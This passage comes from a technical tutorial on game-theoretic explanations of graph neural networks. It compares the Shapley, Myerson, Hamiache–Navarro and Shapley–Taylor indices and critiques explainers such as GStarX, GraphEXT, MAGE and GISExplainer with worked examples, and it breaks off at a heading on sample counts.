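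In a graph without cycles, Myerson's rule moves the dividend of each disconnected set to the smallest connected set that contains it. The dividend of 0.9 on $\{a,b\}$ therefore moves to $\{a,c,b\}$, where it cancels the existing −0.9.

The Myerson value is the only allocation that satisfies two properties. First, the values of the members of each connected component of the graph add up to that component's payoff. Second, removing an edge changes the values of its two endpoints by the same amount, which Myerson called fairness. For example, if we cut the edge between $a$ and $b$ in the chain $a$–$b$–$c$, the values of $a$ and $b$ both drop from 0.15 to 0, while the value of $c$ rises to 0.90.

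Zhang and colleagues find fairness unrealistic. They argue that if the edge between "quite" and "good" breaks, "quite" should lose most of its value because it is neutral by itself, whereas "good" should lose little. But this can happen even when both words lose the same amount. Suppose "good" is worth 0.6 alone, "quite" 0, and the two together 0.8. The Myerson values are then 0.7 for "good" and 0.1 for "quite". Cutting the edge lowers each by 0.1, which is all of the value of "quite" but only a seventh of the value of "good". The alternative that Zhang and colleagues prefer gives the same numbers in this two-word example.

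### The Hamiache–Navarro value

That alternative is the Hamiache–Navarro (HN) value, named after two game theorists. It starts from the surplus that a coalition $S$ generates with a neighbouring player $j$:

$$p(j, S) = v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) - v(\{j\})$$

The idea is that $S$ deserves part of this surplus, because $S$ took part in producing it. So the method builds a new game, the associated game, in which every connected coalition receives a fraction $\tau$ of its surplus with each neighbour:

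$$v^*(S) = v(S) + \tau \sum_{j \text{ next to } S} p(j, S)$$

A disconnected coalition again gets the sum of its components' payoffs. Repeating the same step from $v^*$ gives a sequence of games that, for small enough $\tau$, converges to a limit that doesn't depend on $\tau$. A player's HN value is the payoff it gets on its own in the limit game.

For the running example on the chain $a$–$b$–$c$ with $\tau = 0.5$, two rounds are enough:

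| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{b,c\}$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Round 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Round 2 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.675 | 0.9 |

In the first round, $a$ and $b$ each receive half of the 0.9 they produce together. Since $c$ adds nothing to the pair $\{a,b\}$, the pair's surplus with $c$ is −0.9, and its value drops to 0.45. No surplus remains by the second round, so further rounds change nothing. The HN values are 0.225, 0 and 0.675.

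One can also write the result as a weighted average of marginal contributions. For the end node 1 of a chain 1–2–3, the weights are:

| Coalition that node 1 joins | $\emptyset$ | $\{2\}$ | $\{3\}$ | $\{2,3\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Myerson | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Hamiache–Navarro | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

Both graph-based rules give no weight to $\{3\}$, because nodes 1 and 3 aren't linked. The HN value also shifts some weight from $\{2,3\}$ to $\{2\}$. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower weight to the distance between nodes 1 and 3. If every pair of players is linked, both rules reduce to the Shapley value.

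On the chain $a$–$b$–$c$, the HN weights for the middle node $b$ are 1/2 for joining the empty coalition, 1/2 for joining both ends, and 0 for joining either end alone. Part $b$ scores 0 because it changes the payoff only when it joins $\{a\}$. Part $a$ scores 0.225, although it plays the same role in the payoffs as $b$.

The HN value gives half of a three-node chain's dividend to the middle node and a quarter to each end, whereas the Myerson value gives each node a third. Central nodes therefore score higher than under the Myerson value when the joint effect is positive, and lower when it is negative. The nitro group, taken by itself in the toy network under deletion, has only positive dividends, so its nitrogen's score rises from 3.67 to 4. In the running example, $b$ gets half of the −0.9, which cancels its share of the pair's 0.9.

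### How GStarX uses it

GStarX computes an HN value for every node and keeps the nodes with the highest values, up to the size limit. For graphs of up to ten nodes, it computes the values exactly. Each round of surplus sharing multiplies the list of payoffs by a fixed matrix, so GStarX repeatedly squares that matrix until it stops changing, then applies the result once.

For larger graphs, GStarX samples subgraphs of at most nine nodes each, taking as many subgraphs as the graph has nodes. It computes exact HN values within each subgraph and averages them for each node. This departs further from the definition than ordinary sampling does, because the model never runs on the full graph when GStarX scores the nodes, and no number of samples can reveal an effect that needs ten or more atoms. Most molecules in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues have more than ten atoms, so their results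 are mainly evidence about this local variant.

Part of the case for the HN value is that it resembles message passing, since a single node collects surplus from its neighbours in each round much as it collects messages from them in a GNN layer. The resemblance is real but is weak support, because a GNN's messages depend on learned weights, while surplus sharing follows the same fixed rule for every model. An explanation also doesn't have to be computed the way the prediction was to be faithful.

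In the sentence about the good-natured film, GStarX gave "good" a normalised score of 0.1152, while GraphSVX, which estimates Shapley values, gave it 0.0371. Zhang and colleagues predicted a difference in this direction. However, GraphSVX also handles missing words differently, and GStarX scored this sentence from pieces of at most nine words. Showing that the weighting caused the difference would require computing Shapley and HN values from the same payoffs.

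Information may also pass between the words outside the graph. The node features in this dataset come from BERT, a language model that normally computes each word's representation from the whole sentence. If the features were made that way, the vector for "not" already contains information about "bad", even when "bad" is not in the coalition.

### GraphEXT

*Explainable Graph Neural Networks via Structural Externalities* (Wu, Hao and Fan, 2025) proposes GraphEXT, a method that starts from a broader kind of game. This game allows for externalities, which are the effects of a coalition on players outside it. For example, a company's profit may depend on whether its rivals have merged. The payoff $v(S, P)$ therefore depends on both the coalition $S$ and $P$, the division of all the players, including those outside $S$, into groups.

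GraphEXT draws two random orderings of the nodes. One gives the order in which nodes join $S$. The other, read as a permutation, breaks up into cycles, and the nodes in each cycle form an initial group. GraphEXT cuts the edges between groups. The nodes then leave their groups one by one to join $S$, and GraphEXT records how much the payoff changes each time. It averages these changes over about 100 draws and selects the highest-scoring nodes.

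The method computes the payoff more simply than its description suggests. The published algorithm finds the connected components of $S$, runs the GNN on each, and adds up the outputs. How the nodes outside $S$ are grouped affects only edges outside $S$, which the algorithm never uses. So $v(S,P)$ is the same for every grouping of those nodes, the random groups don't affect the scores, and averaging over joining orders gives the Myerson value.

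This makes the experiments a useful test of the Myerson value instead. Wu and colleagues trained three-layer networks of two types on six datasets, and report higher Fidelity and lower Inverse Fidelity than the other explainers on most of them. For 50 graphs from Graph-Twitter, a dataset of tweets labelled by sentiment, the Fidelity scores were:

| GraphEXT | FlowX | GradCAM | SubgraphX | PGExplainer | GNNExplainer |
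|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

(GradCAM is a gradient-based explainer.) GraphEXT also took about half as long as SubgraphX, 39 seconds per graph against 74.

It's hard to say how much of GraphEXT's lead over SubgraphX comes from Myerson's rule. Some of it may come from GraphEXT's ability to select any set of words, since the words that carry a tweet's sentiment are often scattered and SubgraphX has to return a connected subgraph. Testing GraphEXT's own procedure with ordinary Shapley values would settle the question, but the baselines included neither that version nor GStarX.

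GraphEXT did worse on BA-Shapes with a graph convolutional network when the explanations were large. Wu and colleagues suspect the cause is nodes with many neighbours, which can leave many isolated fragments. GraphEXT's handling of the target node may also contribute. Each BA-Shapes prediction is for a single target node, which GraphEXT adds to every component without using it to join them. Two neighbours of the target with no other link between them count as two components, so their payoff is the sum of two predictions for the same node.

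### When disconnected parts meet in the readout

Wu and colleagues justify adding up the outputs by arguing that a GNN only aggregates information from neighbours, so the components of a graph don't influence each other. This is true of the node representations, but a graph-level prediction also needs a readout, which pools nodes from all components.

When deletion leaves the toy network with only the two oxygens of nitroethane, the oxygens exchange no messages because the nitrogen is gone, and each ends with a 1. Myerson's rule adds the outputs of the two separate components, so it gives the coalition a value of 2. A sum readout also gives 2, but a mean or maximum readout gives 1.

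When absent nodes are deleted, the rule's effect depends on whether the payoff adds up over components. If it does, as with a sum readout followed by a linear output layer, the rule changes nothing, and the Myerson value equals the Shapley value. If it doesn't, the rule replaces the model's output for a disconnected coalition with the sum of its components' payoffs. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) describes the rule as equivalent to assuming that disconnected sets of features have additive influence.

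The assumption fails for the models in this debate. All six GCNs in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments use a mean or maximum readout, and their payoff is a probability, which adds another nonlinear step. In such a network, "not" and "good" can interact in the readout without an edge between them. If "not" lowers the model's output for "good" in this way, the model has a flaw, and a rule that forbids the coalition would hide it.

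The problem is clearest when two groups are redundant. In the earlier game, either $A$ or $B$ is enough for the payoff of 0.9. If the two have no link, as in two ions of a salt, Myerson's rule gives each a score of 0.9. The scores total 1.8, twice the model's payoff for the whole input, and do not show that one group is a backup for the other.

If an inert atom $d$ links the two groups in a chain $A$–$d$–$B$, the total is right again, but the credit goes to odd places:

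| | $A$ | $d$ | $B$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Myerson | 0.60 | −0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Hamiache–Navarro | 0.675 | −0.45 | 0.675 | 0.90 |

Atom $d$ never changes the model's output, so the dummy axiom would give it 0. It gets a negative score because Myerson's rule sets the payoff of $\{A,B\}$ to 1.8, and the payoff falls to 0.9 when $d$ connects the two groups. A reader of the explanation would conclude that $d$ counts against the prediction. With a longer chain of inert atoms between the groups, the Myerson value spreads the −0.9 more thinly over all of them, and the scores of $A$ and $B$ approach 0.9 each.

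### Lone atoms and the zero point

The out-of-distribution problem is a better argument for Myerson's rule, and it is the reason Bui and colleagues build an interaction index on the rule. If the model's output for a few scattered atoms is erratic, replacing it with the sum of the outputs for their connected components might lose nothing.

But the components are often single atoms, and a single atom isn't much like a training molecule either. Under Myerson's rule, an atom that joins before all of its neighbours adds exactly the payoff it has alone. With $k$ neighbours, this happens in $1/(k+1)$ of the joining orders. For an atom at the end of a chain in a 30-atom molecule, this payoff therefore has a weight of 1/2, compared with 1/30 in the Shapley value. So the rule helps only if the model is more reliable on one lone atom than on several scattered ones.

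Myerson's rule also depends on which output counts as zero payoff. Adding a constant to every output doesn't change the Shapley values, but in the Myerson game a coalition's payoff includes that constant once per component, so it affects how much credit each atom gets for joining pieces together. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average probability before adding up components. GraphEXT's algorithm adds the raw outputs, so five isolated atoms with a probability of 0.5 each would have a payoff of 2.5.

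An example in the documentation of Chemprop, a package for predicting molecular properties with GNNs, shows how this could mislead. The model learns from ten molecules to output 1 if a molecule has a hydroxy group (an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen) and −1 if it doesn't. For phenol, a six-carbon ring with one hydroxy group, it predicts 1.048. The Myerson values are 0.814 for the oxygen, 0.611 for the carbon bonded to it, and between −0.200 and 0.040 for each of the other carbons. The documentation concludes that the model has learned to use the neighbouring carbon as well as the oxygen.

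That may be so, but this carbon could also get a positive score from a model that ignores it. For example, a perfect oxygen detector would output 1 for any fragment containing the oxygen and −1 for any other fragment. The Myerson values for phenol would then be 1.5 for the oxygen, 0.33 for the carbon next to it, and −0.17 for each of the other carbons. The neighbouring carbon gets 0.33 because it joins fragments together, which leaves fewer −1s in the total. Adding 1 to all the outputs before applying the rule removes this effect and gives the oxygen all the credit. Chemprop evidently makes no such shift, since its values add up to the raw prediction, so some of the 0.611 could come from the same effect.

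### Choosing a rule

A quick test can show whether the choice between the Shapley and Myerson values matters for a particular model. One can run the GNN on some disconnected coalitions and on each of their components separately, then compare each coalition's payoff with the sum of its components' payoffs. If these nearly always agree, the two values will be close, and the Myerson value is more convenient because it requires the model's output only on connected subgraphs.

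This is probably the usual situation for properties that are sums over a molecule. Homberg, Modlich and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks with Myerson Values for Cheminformatics Approaches*, tested the Myerson value on molecular weight, which is exactly a sum over atoms, and on logP, a measure of how much a substance prefers oil to water, which is roughly a sum over small groups. A good result on these properties suggests that the software works, but it can't reveal the problems with redundancy, because these properties involve hardly any.

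If the payoff of a disconnected coalition differs from the sum of its components' payoffs, the choice between the Shapley and Myerson values depends on what the explanation is for. The Shapley value is the better choice for auditing a model, because an audit should find interactions between distant parts of the graph, especially when two separate groups might substitute for each other. The Myerson value is reasonable when there is independent evidence that the model's outputs on disconnected inputs are noise, or when the user wants to know only about effects that travel along the edges. Before the Myerson value is computed, the payoffs should be shifted so that an uninformative fragment gets 0.

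The case is weaker for the HN value, which treats disconnected coalitions as the Myerson value does but also favours or penalises nodes for their position in the graph, even when the model's payoffs add up over components and need no correction. GStarX may still find good explanations in practice, but experiments would have to show this, because the argument from structure-awareness doesn't establish it.

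Most of this disagreement goes away for predictions about a single node. There is no readout, so if absent nodes are deleted and the target stays in the graph, a node can affect the output only if a path of present nodes connects it to the target. The ordinary Shapley value therefore already takes the graph into account through the payoffs.

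## Measuring interactions between nodes directly

In the running example, part $a$ has a synergy with $b$ and a redundancy with $c$. A single score for $a$ cannot show the two effects separately, so an explainer has to score pairs of parts.

### The discrete derivative

The interaction formula in the discussion of probabilities and logits compared two groups of atoms with nothing else present. The discrete derivative is the same calculation inside any coalition $T$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$:

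$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

This equals $j$'s marginal contribution when $i$ is already there, minus $j$'s marginal contribution when $i$ isn't. As before, positive values mean synergy and negative ones redundancy. The running example has only one other part for each pair, so there are two derivatives per pair:

| Pair | Third part absent | Third part present |
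|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.9 | 0 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 0 | −0.9 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0 | −0.9 |

Parts $a$ and $b$ together add 0.9 if $c is absent and nothing if $c$ is present. Parts $a$ and $c$ interact only when $b$ is present, and then either of them is enough for the full 0.9. So a pair can interact in one coalition and not in another. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal argue in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that an interaction index should take all of these coalitions into account.

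The derivative extends to a set $S$ of any size, with alternating signs:

$$\Delta_S(T) = \sum_{W \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|W|}\, v(T \cup W)$$

If $T$ is empty, this is the dividend of $S$. In general, it is the sum of the dividends of all sets formed by the union of $S$ and any subset of $T$.

### The Shapley interaction index

The Shapley interaction index averages the derivative in the same spirit as the Shapley value. For a set $S$ with $s$ members, in a game with $n$ players,

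$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-s)!}{(n-s+1)!}\, \Delta_S(T)$$

Each weight is the probability of getting that $T$ when the members of $S$ are merged into one player, the players are put in random order, and $T$ is the set of players ahead of the merged one. With three parts, the third is ahead of the merged pair in half the orders, so both columns of the table have weight 1/2. The index is +0.45 for $a$ and $b$, and −0.45 for each of the other two pairs. Fujimoto and colleagues trace the version for pairs to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. Two other researchers rediscovered it twenty years later, and Michel Grabisch extended it to larger sets.

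The index is the Shapley value of $i$ in the game where $j$ is always present, minus its Shapley value in the game where $j$ is always absent. Here $a$ is worth 0 when $c$ is always present and 0.45 when $c$ is gone, because $a$ and $b$ then split the 0.9. From the difference, −0.45, the chemist who wants to replace $c$ could see how much more $a$ will matter afterwards. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, used recursive axioms of this kind, together with linearity, dummy and symmetry, to extend the Shapley value to interactions.

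However, the pair scores are not portions of the prediction. The accompanying single-player scores are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to 0.9, and including the three pair scores, which sum to −0.45, lowers the total to 0.45.

### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, wanted scores for single players and for groups that together add up to the payoff. Their index requires the user to choose an order $k$, the size of the largest set that gets a score. Sets smaller than $k$ receive exactly their dividend. Sets of size $k$ receive an average of derivatives:

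$$I^k(S) = \frac{k}{n} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\, \Delta_S(T) \quad \text{for } |S| = k$$

With $k = 1$ this is the Shapley value. With $k = 2$, each single player's score is the payoff it gets on its own, and only the pairs' scores involve averaging. The weights come from shuffling all the players, without fusing any, and taking $T$ to be the players ahead of both $i$ and $j$. A third player comes before both in a third of the orders, so the weights in the running example are 2/3 for the column where the third part is absent and 1/3 for the other column. The pair of $a$ and $b$ gets $\tfrac{2}{3}(0.9) = 0.6$, and each of the other two pairs gets $\tfrac{1}{3}(-0.9) = -0.3$.

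| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $a,b$ | $a,c$ | $b,c$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.90 |

The second row shows how the game works. Part $c$ yields 0.9 by itself, $a$ and $b$ yield something only as a pair, and the negative entries subtract what would otherwise be counted twice in the molecule.

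The "Taylor" in the Shapley-Taylor index refers to the Taylor series, which describes a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. Here the dividends of the small sets are the derivatives at the empty coalition, and the scores of the largest sets act as the remainder. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that it is the only index that satisfies the linearity, dummy, symmetry, efficiency and interaction distribution axioms. Under interaction distribution, if a payoff requires all members of a set, smaller sets inside it get no credit unless they have the maximum size $k$.

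The scores for each joining order add up to the payoff even before averaging. In the order $a, b, c$, for example, the pair $a,b$ gets 0.9, the pair $a,c$ gets 0 and the pair $b,c$ gets −0.9. Adding $c$'s own 0.9 gives a total of 0.9. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that one could therefore weight the orders unequally and still keep efficiency. The equal weights come from symmetry.

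### Why the two indices differ, and when to use each

Both indices pass the dividends of larger sets on to pairs. The Shapley interaction index gives a pair the share of each dividend that it would get as a merged player, but it pays that share to every pair in the set. The Shapley–Taylor index divides each dividend equally among the pairs. For a dividend of 1, that means:

| Members of the set | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
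|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, each pair | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Shapley interaction index, all pairs | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Shapley–Taylor, each pair | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/15 |
| Shapley–Taylor, all pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The indices agree on every pair if no dividend involves more than two players. If a benzene ring has a dividend that requires all six carbons, that dividend contributes three times its value to the total across the ring's pairs under the Shapley interaction index.

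One could force the Shapley interaction index to add up by subtracting half of each pair score from each of its two members' Shapley values. In the running example, $c$ would then get 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05, more than the payoff of the whole molecule. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that the sign can go wrong too. Suppose three parts each add 1 on their own and all three together add another 12. Each part's Shapley value is 5 and each pair's index is 6, so subtracting leaves −1 for a part that never lowers the output. (Their paper puts the general result at $1 - c/3$ for a joint effect of $c$, but its own formula gives $1 - c/6$.)

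Dhamdhere and colleagues also object to how the Shapley interaction index treats majority games. If any two of three fragments are enough for a payoff of 1, each pair has a derivative of +1 without the third fragment and −1 with it, so the index is 0 for every pair. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each pair 1/3. They find the zeros unexpected because the payoff arises entirely from pairs. But the Shapley interaction index measures how much a fragment's Shapley value changes when another fragment is always present rather than always absent, and 0 is correct because the value is 0.5 in both cases. As Fujimoto and colleagues warn, it would be a mistake to read 0 as "no interaction".

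The Shapley interaction index suits questions about two particular parts, such as whether replacing one will make the other more important. The Shapley–Taylor index is better for dividing up a whole prediction, or for any procedure that adds scores together. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied it to a text classifier. For a film review beginning "A crisp psychological drama", the interaction between "A" and "crisp" made up 0.48 of the total change in the output, although "A" had almost no effect by itself. They infer that the model gives "crisp" extra weight at the start of a review, a pattern they would not have found from single-word scores.

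The Shapley–Taylor index relies on the model's output for small fragments, a weakness for GNNs that its axioms don't prevent. At order 2, the score of a single atom is its isolation score, the model's output for that atom without any neighbours. The pair scores also give more weight to small fragments. For a pair in a 30-atom molecule, $T$ contains 9.3 of the other 28 atoms on average, compared with 14 under the Shapley interaction index. If the model behaves erratically on fragments, this will probably affect the Shapley–Taylor scores more.

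Preselection can also miss interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues had texts with too many words for an exact calculation, so they measured interactions only among words with high single scores. In a large molecule, this could discard the backup parts $a$ and $b$, whose single scores are low because of their interactions.

### The Myerson–Taylor index

MAGE, the explainer by Bui and colleagues, applies the Shapley–Taylor formula to the payoffs of the Myerson game, which gives the Myerson–Taylor index. This index equals the Myerson value at order 1 and the Shapley–Taylor index on a graph where every pair of nodes has an edge.

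Bui and colleagues prove that it is the only index with five properties:

- Linearity: the same axiom as for the Shapley value.
- Restricted null player: suppose a node adds only its own payoff whenever it joins other nodes to form a connected subgraph. Then its single score is that payoff, and it has no interactions.
- Coalitional fairness: if two models differ only in the payoff of one connected set, then all subsets of that set with the same size change their scores by the same amount.
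- Interaction distribution: the Shapley–Taylor axiom, applied to connected sets.
- Component efficiency: as with the Myerson value, the scores within each connected component add up to its payoff.

The Myerson–Taylor index has the same trouble with redundancy as the Myerson value. On the chain $a$–$c$–$b$, all pair scores are 0, so the index misses the backup pair. On the chain $A$–$d$–$B$, where $A$ and $B$ are each sufficient and $d$ is inert, the Shapley–Taylor index assigns the whole −0.9 to the pair $A$ and $B$. The Myerson–Taylor index assigns −0.3 to each of the three pairs, so $d$ appears to interact with both groups. The restricted null player axiom doesn't rule this out, because $d$ joins two groups whose payoffs don't simply add.

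Bui and colleagues acknowledge that the index lets all nodes in a connected component share information freely, whereas a GNN with few layers passes messages only a few hops.

### From a matrix of pairs to several motifs

MAGE estimates the order-2 scores from 200 random orders and stores them in a matrix $B$, with single nodes on the diagonal and pairs elsewhere. It then scores a group of nodes by adding up the entries inside the group:

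$$\text{GrAttr}(S) = \sum_{i \le j,\ i,j \in S} \left[ \tau B_{ij}^{+} + (1-\tau) B_{ij}^{-} \right]$$

Here $B^+$ keeps only the positive entries and $B^-$ only the negative ones. The user chooses $\tau$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\tau = 1$ ignores all negative entries, and $\tau = 1/2$ treats both signs equally.

Once the matrix exists, scoring another subgraph takes no further model calls, whereas SubgraphX has to sample coalitions again for each candidate. In the toy network under deletion, the plain sum of the entries for the nitro group is 10.67, between its isolation score of 10 and its merged-player value of 11. In the running example, the sums can rank candidates differently from the merged-player value (the parts form the chain $a$–$b$–$c$, so the Myerson–Taylor and Shapley–Taylor scores are the same):

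| Candidate | $\{c\}$ | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{b,c\}$ | $\{a,b,c\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged-player value | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Sum of matrix entries | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Adding the redundant part $b$ to $c$ raises the merged-player value from 0.60 to 0.90 but lowers the sum from 0.90 to 0.60. Scoring with the matrix therefore avoids the misleading explanation that highlights $c$ together with half of its backup.

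Bui and colleagues tested how well such sums predict the effect of a group of image patches. They cut each of 50 photographs into 49 patches and compared the predicted effects of groups with the model's actual outputs. For a ResNet classifier, pair scores had smaller errors than sums of single-patch values, both for keeping a group and for removing it. For a vision transformer, the Myerson–Taylor sums had smaller errors for keeping groups (0.032, against 0.057 for Myerson values) but larger errors for removing them (0.075 against 0.064). Bui and colleagues conclude that pair scores approximate groups better, but this was true in only three of the four comparisons.

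The last step is a search for up to $m$ motifs, which must be connected, must not overlap, and may contain at most $M$ nodes in total. MAGE maximises the sum of the absolute values of their scores:

$$\max_{S_1, \dots, S_m} \sum_{l=1}^{m} \left| \text{GrAttr}(S_l) \right|$$

It turns this into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and passes it to a commercial solver. The solver starts without the connectivity requirement and adds constraints whenever its best solution violates that requirement.

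For the chain $a$–$b$–$c$, with room for two motifs and all three parts, the main options score as follows:

| Motifs | $\tau = 1/2$ | $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c\}$ | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| $\{a,b,c\}$ | 0.45 | 1.5 |
| $\{a\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ | 0.30 | 0.9 |

With $\tau = 1/2$, the search returns the two mechanisms separately, which is what a reader would want to know. With $\tau = 1$, separating them scores the same as merging them, because the −0.3 entries no longer count. More generally, merging two neighbouring motifs can never lower the total at $\tau = 1$. Bui and colleagues used this setting in their main experiments because the known motifs in their datasets all support the prediction. This choice does little harm when the motifs lie far apart in the graph, as nitro groups often do.

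The absolute value lets MAGE report motifs that lower the prediction. Bui and colleagues trained a GNN to distinguish graphs with a house-shaped motif from graphs with a 3×3 grid, then added a five-node cycle to a grid example. MAGE returned the grid with $\tau = 1$, and both the grid and the cycle with $\tau = 1/2$. The cycle resembles part of a house, so it may have pushed the model towards the wrong class. In a film review that the model classified as negative, MAGE identified "entertaining tricks" as evidence against that classification.

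Values of $\tau$ near 0 need more care because a negative entry between two nodes can mean that they are redundant, not that either one lowers the output. At $\tau = 0$, the whole running example scores −0.6, although no part of it ever reduces the payoff.

### The ablation

To test whether Myerson's rule helps, Bui and colleagues ran MAGE with both indices, with and without the connectivity requirement in the search. They measured the overlap between the selected nodes and the known motif using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match:

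| Index | Connected motifs required | BA-2Motifs | BA-HouseGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | No | 0.699 | 0.634 |
| Shapley–Taylor | Yes | 0.709 | 0.636 |
| Myerson–Taylor | No | 0.854 | 0.819 |
| Myerson–Taylor | Yes | 0.858 | 0.832 |

On BA-2Motifs, changing the index from Shapley–Taylor to Myerson–Taylor raises F1 from 0.709 to 0.858, while the connectivity requirement adds 0.01 or less. This comparison of indices is better evidence for Myerson's rule than the GraphEXT experiments, because the two versions differ only in the payoffs of disconnected coalitions. But the task favours the rule, because every graph in these datasets contains a single connected motif that determines its class, so there are no distant substitutes that the rule could hide.

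A second test filled the matrix with edge scores instead and kept the search. On BA-2Motifs, F1 was 0.43 with edge scores from GNNExplainer and 0.55 with Shapley values of edges, so the search alone doesn't explain MAGE's results. Edge scores leave a zero in the matrix for any two nodes not joined by an edge, even if they interact through a node between them.

### Growing a subgraph by its interactions

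*GraphGI* (2024) introduced a method that builds an explanation edge by edge, adding whichever edge makes the interactions inside the subgraph strongest. A later version renames it GISExplainer. It explains predictions about single nodes, and its players are edges.

GISExplainer defines the interaction of a group of edges $A$ as the group's merged-player value minus the sum of its members' separate values. Each member's value comes from a game without the rest of the group. For two players, this interaction equals the Shapley interaction index. In the running example, the merged value of $\{a,c\}$ is 0.9, $a$ has a value of 0.45 without $c$, and $c$ has a value of 0.9 without $a$, so the interaction is again −0.45. GISExplainer scores the importance of a subgraph by summing the absolute interactions of all groups of two or more edges inside it.

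The search starts at the target node. At each step, it adds the edge at its current node that increases the importance most, then moves to that edge's other end. It stops when it runs out of edges or the importance falls.

This score counts interactions regardless of their sign. In the running example, the pairs $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ both score 0.45, although the first pair works together and the second is redundant. The score excludes the effects of single edges, so if a model added up independent contributions from its edges, every subgraph would have an importance of 0 and the search would have no basis for choosing between them.

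It is also slow, since a subgraph of ten edges contains 1,013 groups to score. GISExplainer skips disconnected coalitions, which cut its average time per node on the citation network Cora from 48,242 seconds to 3,154, still almost an hour. Myerson's rule gives these coalitions another payoff, but GISExplainer drops them, so its values no longer satisfy efficiency.

In tests on 20 nodes per dataset, GISExplainer reached a Fidelity of 0.85 at a Sparsity of 0.86 for a graph convolutional network on BA-Shapes, while SubgraphX reached 0.64 at 0.42. On Cora, GISExplainer had twice SubgraphX's Fidelity (0.18 against 0.09), but its explanations were somewhat larger. The experiments did not include the same search with an ordinary Shapley score, so they don't show how much the interactions contributed to these results.

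### Effects that need more than two nodes

At order 2, the Shapley–Taylor index includes every joint effect of three or more nodes in the pair scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 when all six carbons of a ring are present and 0 otherwise. The index gives 1/15 to each of the 15 pairs, including carbons on opposite sides of the ring. A model in which every pair independently adds 1/15 would produce the same scores, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the model recognises rings. In nitroethane, with absent nodes deleted, the two oxygens get a pair score of 0.67, although they interact only when the nitrogen is present.

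Muschalik and colleagues, whose exact calculations found the six-carbon dividend of a benzene ring, ran into this problem with pyridine, which is a benzene ring with a nitrogen in place of one carbon. Their GNN correctly predicted that the molecule contains no benzene. The nitrogen had no effect by itself, but its pair scores with the neighbouring carbons were not zero. The researchers suspect these scores are remnants of larger joint effects.

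Raising the order helps. At order 3, the pairs in the ring-detecting model drop to 0, and each of the 20 triples gets 1/20. The model with independent pairs keeps its pair scores and has no triples, so the two are now easy to tell apart. On BA-2Motifs, order 3 also improved MAGE:

| Index | F1, order 2 | F1, order 3 | Time, order 2 | Time, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.709 | 0.92 | 11.4 s | 104.2 s |
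| Myerson–Taylor | 0.86 | 0.96 | 5.1 s | 56.8 s |

At order 3, the Shapley–Taylor version beats the order-2 Myerson–Taylor version, and the gap between the two indices shrinks from 0.15 to 0.04. Much of the apparent advantage of Myerson's rule in the ablation may therefore have come from how the effects of larger groups of nodes were assigned to pairs.

Measuring interactions directly takes roughly ten times as long, makes the search problem harder and produces many more scores. A 30-atom molecule has 465 scores at order 2, 4,525 at order 3 and 31,930 at order 4. Few people would read even 465 scores, so it is often more practical to use pair scores to find a suspicious group and then compute that group's dividend directly. For a six-atom ring this takes 64 model calls, one for each subset of the ring, however large the rest of the molecule is.

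## Counting model calls and choosing a way to compute the values

An explainer spends most of its time running the GNN, so model calls are a convenient unit of cost. These are the basic prices:

| What one computes | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Removal score of one candidate | 1, once the full prediction is known |
| Merged-player value of one candidate, from 100 samples | 200 |
| Exact values for a graph of $n$ nodes | $2^n$ |

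Scoring 300 candidates therefore takes 301 calls with the removal score and 60,000 with sampled Shapley values. The exact calculation takes 1,024 calls for ten nodes, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. At a millisecond per call, these take about one second, 17 minutes and 12 days. The same $2^n$ outputs are also enough to compute the merged-player value of every candidate, every dividend and every interaction index.

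Sampling takes fewer model calls per score when one wants scores for all the single nodes. If the nodes join one at a time in a random order, each step gives a marginal contribution for the node that joins, and the payoff after one step is also the payoff before the next. For a 30-atom molecule, 100 orders take 2,902 calls and give 100 samples for every atom, whereas sampling each atom separately would take 6,000 calls.

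### How many samples are enough

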